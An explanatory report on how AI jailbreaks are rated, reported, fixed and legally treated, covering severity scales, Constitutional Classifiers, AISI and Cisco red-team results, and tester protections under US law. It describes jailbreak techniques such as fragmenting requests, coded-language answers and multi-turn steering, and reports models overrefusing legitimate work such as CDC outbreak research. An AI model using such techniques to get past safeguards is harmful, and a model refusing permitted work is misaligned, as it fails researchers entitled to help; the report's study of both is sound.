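Developers judge most reports about their own models. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which both reports jailbreaks and tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and never guarantee that they will act.

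The rule against lowering a level applies only after the scores are added, so a developer that wants to play down a problem can still choose low scores. The largest opportunity to do so is at the first step, where judging the capability gain to be zero ends the process. A scorer who stopped there would apparently never reach the stage where other considerations could raise the level.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It recommends that an independent body run the scale instead, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks and other problems such as poisoned training data. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome, but the argument for an independent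 body doesn't depend on choosing OWASP. An outside scorer would also have helped Anthropic in June, when its finding that the jailbreak was minor came from its own tests and an expert it had picked.

Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too much on any single score, because CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped using CVSS to set federal agencies' repair deadlines and adopted a method that considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Similarly, a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot can be a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers. None of the four CJS axes measures what the model is connected to, although a scorer could presumably raise the level to account for it.

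### Other kinds of harm

The CJS is a scale for cyberattacks, and parts of it would work badly in other fields. In biology, for instance, breadth could be misleading, because an attacker who wants to spread one disease needs help with only one pathogen. A jailbreak that works only for that pathogen could be as dangerous as one that works for 20. Capability gain would still be the right place to start, but it would be much harder to measure. Anthropic could run Amazon's test on eight other models in a few days, but nobody can safely test which models could help someone cause an epidemic.

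Capability gain is the wrong measure for some harms. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, the harm comes from giving that answer to that person, so it hardly matters that similar text is available on the internet. A scorer who compared the answer with existing tools would give it a severity score of zero.

0DIN, an AI security group, instead starts its scale from the forbidden content. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a method based on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it to new subjects. Thal's *JEF Framework Expansion* (2026) reports that the method also measures, from 0 to 100, how much prohibited material the model produces on subjects including illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. These scores contribute to a total from 0 to 10.

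The two scales can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose a technique gets eight companies' chatbots to give the same dangerous answer. On 0DIN's scale, the technique is more serious because it affects more models. On the CJS, it could be less serious for each company, because an attacker could get the answer from any of the other seven. 0DIN's scale is better for deciding whom to warn, and the CJS is better for deciding how much one company's fix would achieve.

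### Since July

Anthropic said it would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. It promised to start on preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed that a jailbreak was of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It also opened a program on HackerOne for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

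In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, proposed a jailbreak rating system, also modeled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, says it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, so the Forum may have built on the July draft. A shared scale, if adopted, would be more useful than a separate one for each company.

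Companies could show that they had adopted a scale by publishing ratings for real jailbreaks, including embarrassing ones, with enough reasoning for others to challenge them. Governments would have to make a different commitment, because the CJS draft rates jailbreaks but doesn't specify which rating should lead to a model's removal from the market. In June, Politico reported that Anthropic and the administration were working on a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. Even if both sides had agreed then that Amazon's finding was a CJS-1, the government could still have decided that a CJS-1 was too serious for a model as capable as Fable 5.

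## Do reported jailbreaks get fixed, and are models getting harder to break?

Developers can usually stop a reported prompt from working, but the same idea may work again when reworded. The best-protected models have still become much harder to jailbreak on the subjects their developers worry about most, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks. An attacker may need only minutes to jailbreak them on other subjects, or to jailbreak other companies' models.

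### What a developer can do with a report

The easiest response to a reported jailbreak is to rewrite the system prompt, which a developer can do without changing the model. Cisco, a maker of network equipment that also tests AI models, recommends a strong system prompt that users can't override, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). Such a prompt is hard to write because the model processes it in the same stream of text as the user's messages. A new rule against one fictional scenario also does little to stop jailbreaks that use a different scenario.

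Retraining the model takes more time and computing power, but it can change behavior much more. OpenAI tested its models without their other safeguards on a set of biology jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of the high-risk ones, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3 percent. On jailbreaks involving moderate violence, the refusal rate rose from 21.6 to 94.7 percent. Astra's high scores are more informative than Sol's low ones because these prompts, like those in the cybersecurity set, targeted older models.

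Retraining can also make a model refuse too much. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 2.2 percent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1 percent for Sol, although the company reports fewer needless refusals on sensitive topics in general. OpenAI also suspects that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, resisted some jailbreaks partly because it refuses more requests overall. Because a model learns to refuse from examples, a jailbreak unlike those examples may still work.

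A developer can add or retrain a classifier faster than it can retrain the main model. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5 during its dispute with the government. But the classifier takes computing power and blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block penetration testing, even with the target owner's consent, until the company had better ways to restrict access to trusted users. A classifier trained to recognize one way of disguising a request may also miss another.

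Suspending an account stops one person but doesn't change the model, and that person may open a new account or pass the prompt on. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI suspended users who had asked about such weapons, but some had already received step-by-step guides. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because it can also affect people doing defensive work. The company can instead make the model more cautious for a particular account. Businesses that build on its models can also label requests by user, so OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole business.

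The most thorough fix is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. This requires training a new model, so it can't quickly fix a newly reported jailbreak, and it also takes knowledge away from scientists with good reasons to want it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed this method on protein models with downloadable weights and found it effective and selective, though further training could potentially undo it. That is less of a problem for ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights outsiders can't download, but a capable chatbot might work out some of the missing information or find it online. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, wants companies to withhold much more biological information and share it only with approved users, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*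 (2026).

Some evidence suggests that fixes now cover more than the exact wording of a reported jailbreak. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retried previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks, along with systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a working exploit on its benchmark. In 2023, by contrast, Shen and colleagues could make blocked prompts work again by changing a tenth of the words. However, OpenAI still succeeded when it searched for new techniques.

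An outside test of Anthropic's models found a similar pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three AI judges voting on each apparent success. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, which are harder to prepare for because the developer can't collect them all in advance.

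### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one of its fixes, Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a "constitution", in this case a set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer. That version refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and required 23 percent more computation. The refusals and the extra computation both made it harder to use in a commercial product.

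*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. These disguises also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy even less.

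Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but cost 50 percent more to run than the older design. To cut the cost, the researchers added a first stage called a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

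final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination catches more attacks than either does alone.

People then attacked each design, looking for one technique that worked on all eight forbidden questions in Anthropic's test. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of relevant details. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as one from an unprotected model, so an answer counted as "comparable in detail" could still be missing a good deal of information. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it produced passing answers to more than five questions.

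| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| January 2026 system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the older design succeeded on all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average. One jailbreak of the exchange classifier also succeeded on all eight, after 100 hours. Bounty participants found no such jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found one that succeeded on all eight for the January system, and its only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

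The January system's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. It adds less than 1 percent, assuming the older design in the table added 23 percent, as the original version did. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 percent suggests, because the researchers' own version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

The jailbreak counts are also too small to prove much about robustness. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the average is m and jailbreaks turn up at random, the chance of finding one or none is

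e^(−m) × (1 + m)

For m = 3.7, a system no better than the older design would have about a 12 percent chance of getting the January result by luck. At the exchange classifier's rate, the chance is almost 50 percent, so the exchange classifier and the January system may be equally hard to break.

In February 2026, the month after the paper appeared, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Attackers who can automate their search don't have to spend those hours writing prompts by hand.

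### How long it takes government experts

AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to break them. Xander Davies of AISI said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team took about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. It also says its team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

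The 40-fold difference doesn't mean that finding a new jailbreak became 40 times harder. The team broke the first model in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours probably included a search for a new one. The comparison is still relevant to safety, because criminals can use public attacks too.

In spring 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the fix.

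AISI's results for the next model, GPT-5.6, were less precise but no more reassuring. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

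These figures don't form a trend, because the seven hours were for biology and the six for cyberattacks, and the testers changed too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders make progress. If both sides improve at the same rate, the number of hours will stay the same even though last year's methods would now fail.

### Cisco's tests

Cisco's results seem at first to contradict the idea that models have become harder to break. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five user messages, gradually steering the conversation until they obtained information about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays this finding under a headline that puts attack success rates at up to 88 percent.

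The 88 percent figure almost certainly comes from a different test. Constantin gives a range of 8 to 88 percent across 15 models, which matches a Cisco report from May that covered many kinds of harm. The figure shouldn't be read as the success rate for questions about biological weapons.

For the May report, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested the 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and with 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal. The conversational attacks succeeded at these rates:

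| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13.4% |
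| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.9% |

Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat easier to break than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did about as badly as GPT-5.2. Each model faced only about 470 attacks, spread over roughly 100 conversations, so small differences could be chance. Switching on reasoning in Grok, so that the model works through a problem before answering, halved the attack success rate, a drop far too large to be chance.

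Cisco emphasizes that attacks succeed more often when the attacker persists. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7 percent of single prompts succeeded, compared with 24.7 percent of conversational attacks. For Amazon's three Nova models, however, the success rate was much lower in conversations than for single prompts. Since Cisco used different attacks for the two tests, the differences may partly reflect its choice of prompts.

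Some features of the test made the models look weaker than the products people use. Cisco tested them without the filters and system prompts of a finished chatbot, and deliberately included prompts that had a high success rate. It also counted failures such as profanity, which are much milder than help with a weapon. Attack success rates ranged from 3.7 percent for bomb threats to 61.3 percent for murder, with fewer than 100 attacks on each subject.

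But the test may also understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Cisco counted attacks rather than conversations, and the average conversation contained nearly five attacks. A conversation in which the model refused four times and then answered could count as four failed attacks and one successful one.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. It sells AI Defense, which its *Security in the AI World* (2025) promotes as a way for businesses to secure the AI applications they build. A finding that no model can protect itself helps sell it. This is a reason to look closely at how Cisco chose its prompts, though the low rates for several models suggest it didn't simply set out to make everyone look bad.

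### How both results can be true

AISI's seven hours is the time experts needed to find a technique, while Cisco's five turns is the length of an attack once the technique is known. A jailbreak that took a week to develop might need only one message. Constantin's article does not say how long Cisco's researchers spent developing theirs.

The two groups also had different standards for success. AISI looks for a technique that reliably produces accurate, harmful help across many requests. In Cisco's July test, researchers reportedly obtained some information about biological weapons, which could be anything from textbook material to serious assistance. A jailbreak that gets one useful answer may be fairly easy to find even on a model that resists universal jailbreaks for hours.

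How well a model resists jailbreaks also depends on the type of harm. On one model, Davies and his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. So a screenshot of a chatbot's vile output, posted on the day of its release, may have been easy to produce even if the developer is right that the model's biological safeguards are strong.

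The developer matters about as much. Davies found that the newest models from some companies took 30 minutes to break, while those from others took five hours. Cisco found xAI's and Google's models far easier to break than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. FAR.AI found the same division in July with newer models, though it measured the attacker's costs instead of success rates. The difference between the companies is probably real, since these groups agree despite using such different methods.

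A company can also improve its results by making its models refuse more requests, but this may cause harm too. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because they might block health researchers.

### How much credit outsiders deserve

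Davies attributes most of the improvement to the companies' investment in classifiers and special training. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Some people had expected a stronger link, because they thought models would resist jailbreaks once they were intelligent enough to understand what was going on.

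Investment and outside reports are hard to separate because the reports help companies decide what to spend money on. AISI's findings led directly to changes in GPT-5.6, and Amazon's report led to a new classifier for Fable 5. Testing of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers revealed the weaknesses that the exchange classifier was meant to fix. The paper thanks AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, FAR.AI and the bounty participants. Most of these testers had the developer's agreement, though, so their successes mainly support the case for formal red-teaming.

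Improvements that clearly came from uninvited testers are harder to find. Hobbyists have published many jailbreaks for drug recipes, insults and similar content since 2022, yet Davies's team found that most harms outside biology still took only minutes to jailbreak. The companies' priorities therefore seem to matter more than the number of reports. Public jailbreaks may have influenced those priorities by embarrassing the companies, but the published accounts don't show how much.

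Developers now find many jailbreaks by machine, so Esvelt overstated their dependence on outside experts when he told reporters, according to The Star, "Anything where there isn’t an expert warning them, they can’t fix". OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. But AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, so Esvelt is right that the company needed outsiders to tell it what it had missed.

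## What legal risks do independent testers run, and what protects them?

An independent tester who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot almost always breaks a contract, and the usual penalty is losing the account. Criminal charges are much less likely. There appears to be no public case of anyone being charged, or sued by a developer, merely for jailbreaking a chatbot through their own account. The legal risk is greater if the tester comes back after a ban, accesses other people's data or gets the model to produce something that is illegal to possess.

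### Losing the account

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid jailbreaking in the terms users accept. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Its *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", and its *Services Agreement* applies the same rule to businesses.

Taken literally, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing covers people who never jailbreak anything. A psychologist who asks ChatGPT 50 plain questions about self-harm to see how it responds is testing its safety, and OpenAI didn't ask for the test. Yet the same policy allows people to use OpenAI's models for research, evaluation and benchmarking. It doesn't define the difference between benchmarking and unsolicited safety testing.

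Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' tracking page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy also forbids opening a new account after a ban and using Claude to get around the guardrails of other services. A tester who has Claude write jailbreaks for ChatGPT could therefore lose accounts with both companies.

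Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) ban "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" outside the company's own testing programs. Testers have more to lose here, because Google can delete their whole Google Account, which may hold years of email, photos and documents. Testing from a second account under a false name would also break the rule against hiding one's identity to violate the terms.

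Google may respond more gently at first. On the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google says it will send a notice when it confirms a violation, and that repeated violations may lead to restrictions. The policy allows exceptions on scientific or educational grounds but doesn't explain how to get one.

Companies have suspended the accounts of people who were testing in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney, an image-generation company, suspended more researchers than the others. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge what they had done. It also notes that OpenAI often enforced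 its rules laxly.

The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. After he published evidence that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account is also difficult when the company blocks the person's credit card and email address.

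A suspension in October 2026 shows how easily a company can misjudge a researcher, although the case didn't involve jailbreaking. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the case of a security researcher known as log4j, who had used OpenAI's tools to study the software on his own Samsung television. OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse", and he lost access to about $500 in credit. Eleven days later the company restored the account and apologized for its mistake. An OpenAI researcher who goes by roon explained that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw. By then the case had caused an uproar online, which a less well-known researcher might not be able to count on.

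Both OpenAI and Google let users appeal. This is an improvement at Google, where Longpre and colleagues found no evidence of an appeals process in 2024. They found such evidence at only three of the seven developers they examined. An appeal may still take too long to save a study. A doctoral student who loses access to a model two weeks before a deadline may have to drop the experiment even if the company later apologizes.

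The developer could also sue for breach of contract. This is unlikely, because the developer would have to show that a few forbidden answers had cost it money, and suing a researcher would bring bad publicity. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with individual American users to private arbitration, but let the company ask a court to stop someone from abusing its services. Businesses take on more risk than individuals. A security firm that tests under OpenAI's terms agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues OpenAI over the firm's use of ChatGPT.

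Testers can also lose the places where they publish. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had closed a community devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT, citing a rule that usually covers interference with the site. X announced terms that would prohibit jailbreaking from January 15, 2026, a change spotted by Pliny the Liberator, who posts many of his jailbreaks there.

### Is jailbreaking a form of hacking?

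The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet, according to EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). EFF, a digital rights group, has campaigned for years to narrow the law. The act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access", but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It also lets victims sue, although a company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

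A customer who logs in to ChatGPT with a valid account is authorized to use it, so the question is whether a jailbreak exceeds that authorization. The most important precedent is Van Buren v. United States (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a Georgia police officer had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by looking up a license plate in a police database in exchange for a bribe. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. As PYMNTS, a business news site, summarizes the ruling, people exceed their authorization when they enter areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to see.

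Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that the CFAA nonetheless covers jailbreaks, which the article includes under "prompt injection." On this view, the developer uses built-in restrictions to close parts of the model to the public, and a user who gets the model to disregard them reaches those parts. Kilovaty suggests ways to limit prosecution to a small number of dangerous cases.

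The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a jailbreak takes the user to a different part of the computer. The Van Buren ruling makes sense for a database, where some files are open to a police officer and others are closed. A chatbot uses the same weights and the same text box to explain how to make a weapon as it does to give a soup recipe. The forbidden answer did not exist until the model wrote it, so it is hard to say which closed area the user entered.

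A prosecutor could argue that a jailbreak is more like breaking in than like Van Buren's misuse of his own login, because it gets past classifiers, which are technical barriers. The Supreme Court also left open whether written rules, and not only technical barriers, can make an area off-limits. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concludes that the CFAA's application to attacks on AI remains "a significant open question". It also finds that the risk of federal prosecution has eased for many other kinds of research, but that claims such as breach of contract have begun to replace it.

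Some related acts are closer to what the law prohibits than an ordinary jailbreak is. A system prompt is stored text that some companies try to keep from users, so extracting one looks more like reading a restricted file. Someone who lies about their identity to get into a program for vetted researchers, or logs in with another person's password, has gotten past a restriction on who may have access.

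Returning after a ban is also riskier than the original jailbreak. The law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the case of Power Ventures, which collected data from Facebook with users' consent. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook sent a formal letter telling it to stop. Amazon's recent lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet software can act for users on Amazon's site, was the first in which a court applied this reasoning to AI agents. A developer could use the same reasoning against a tester who opens a new account after a clear written ban, and the tester could no longer plausibly claim to have permission.

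When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging, among other things, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a reason for researchers to worry, although OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a tester.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), among other claims. It accused the group of stealing customers' credentials, using them to get past the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service, and selling the access to others. The alleged theft makes this case much easier to win than one against a customer who only typed a clever prompt, so a victory for Microsoft would not settle whether jailbreaking alone violates the CFAA.

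### The copyright rule on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress wrote it with copy protection on films and software in mind. Since a chatbot is software behind technical controls, researchers feared that a developer might use the section against them. Companies can sue under it, and deliberate violations for profit can be crimes.

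Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one to cover testing AI systems for bias and other untrustworthy behavior. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in support of protecting such research. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the office, acknowledged that red-teaming was useful but denied the request.

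The reason for the denial helped the researchers more than it hurt them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office concluded that three common techniques do not violate section 1201 in the first place, so they need no exemption:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past an AI system's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time

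The center published its analysis on behalf of people who had lobbied for this clarification. They had reason to present the outcome as a success, but they still called the lack of an exemption "the bad news". An exemption would have given testers a firm rule. The office's opinion gives them a strong argument if a developer threatens to sue, but a court could disagree with it. The opinion also doesn't cover other techniques, such as breaking encryption to study a model for bias. Researchers can request an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027.

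The opinion covers only section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban may be legal under copyright law, but it breaks Anthropic's policy, and a developer could argue that it violates the CFAA.

### When the answer itself is illegal

For most jailbreaks, the legal risk depends mainly on how the tester got the answer. But possessing some material, most clearly sexual imagery of children, is a crime however the person obtained it. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some places, even for red-teaming, and that the risk is greatest with systems that produce images or video.

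In May 2024, US federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion, a model anyone can download, to produce obscene images of children. He was not a safety tester, and the case did not depend on a jailbreak. But a tester who produced similar images would have to persuade prosecutors or a jury that their purpose mattered, and the law may not make that distinction.

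The developer is also likely to report the attempt. OpenAI's policy commits it to reporting apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. Anthropic promises to inform the relevant authorities. A company that finds a bomb recipe in a customer's chat may only close the account, so child sexual abuse material is one of the few subjects on which a single prompt could lead directly to a criminal investigation.

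No company can give testers permission to break this law. A bug bounty can authorize them to attack the company's own safeguards, but it can't make the resulting images legal to possess. That is why FLARE-AI's form does not accept reports of such material. A tester who suspects that a model can produce these images can report the suspicion without trying to confirm it.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments write clear rules for this kind of testing, and protections where appropriate. Without them, honest testers will avoid the subject but people who want the images will not, so the models may be least well tested for one of the worst things they can produce.

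### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that a person did good-faith security research and intended to (quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023). Robertson reports in *Justice department cfaa hacking law guideline limits security research* that prosecutors also shouldn't charge people just for breaking a website's terms of service. This is at least as useful to jailbreakers as the protection for research, because many of them have only broken terms of service.

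Work counts as good-faith research only if the person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, tries to avoid harming anyone, and uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. An academic who reports a jailbreak to the developer and withholds the prompt could probably meet this standard. Someone who jailbreaks models for fun might not, and most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed said they did it for fun. A hobbyist who does no harm may have to rely on the rule about terms of service instead.

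It is also unclear whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. If a tester gets a chatbot to produce racist jokes, the result is embarrassing, but the tester hasn't broken into anything. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty in 2023, which gave prosecutors a reason to say that jailbreakers aren't doing security research.

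When the policy appeared, Harley Geiger, then at the security company Rapid7, pointed out that companies could still sue researchers under the CFAA and that local prosecutors could bring cases under state laws. He told Insurance Journal (2022) that rebalancing the law "will take an act of Congress." The department can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress, which matters to a researcher planning a multi-year project.

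### What the companies promise

Many software companies offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws under stated rules. AI developers offer them too, but in 2024 these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and left out jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their promises much weaker because they could decide afterwards that the safe harbor didn't apply.

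Cohere and OpenAI were partial exceptions. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its models if testers disclosed the results properly, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper. This safe harbor seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's present ban on unsolicited safety testing. A researcher could argue that the safe harbor overrides the ban, but would risk their account.

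In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. The company says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But elsewhere in the policy, it tells researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for the whole industry. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. Authorization matters because the CFAA only covers access that lacks or exceeds it. If the owner had stated in writing that the tester had permission,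 it would be hard for anyone, including a prosecutor, to show that the tester lacked it.

HackerOne's accompanying guide addresses some of the weaknesses Longpre and colleagues had found. Under it, a company shouldn't decide unilaterally whether someone acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection after the research is done. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The guide explicitly mentions attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, so jailbreaks qualify for protection.

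Companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, though, while HackerOne turns on its older one for ordinary security research by default in new programs. Adopting the AI version also doesn't widen a program's scope, so if a program covers a company's website but not its chatbot, the safe harbor doesn't cover testing the chatbot.

HackerOne has not named any AI developer as an adopter of its new safe harbor, either in its announcement or in its guide. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, which means that Anthropic runs programs on HackerOne's platform, not that it has accepted the safe harbor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked for comment. Companies that adopt the safe harbor get a badge on their program page, so a tester can check before starting.

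### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and 22 co-authors wanted developers to go further. They published their proposal in March 2024 with an open letter. Hundreds of researchers and others signed the letter, according to a blog post by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. The proposal has two parts because testers face two threats.

The first part is a legal safe harbor, in which the developer would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It would consider their work authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that conflicted with the research. In return, testers would stay within the stated scope, report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

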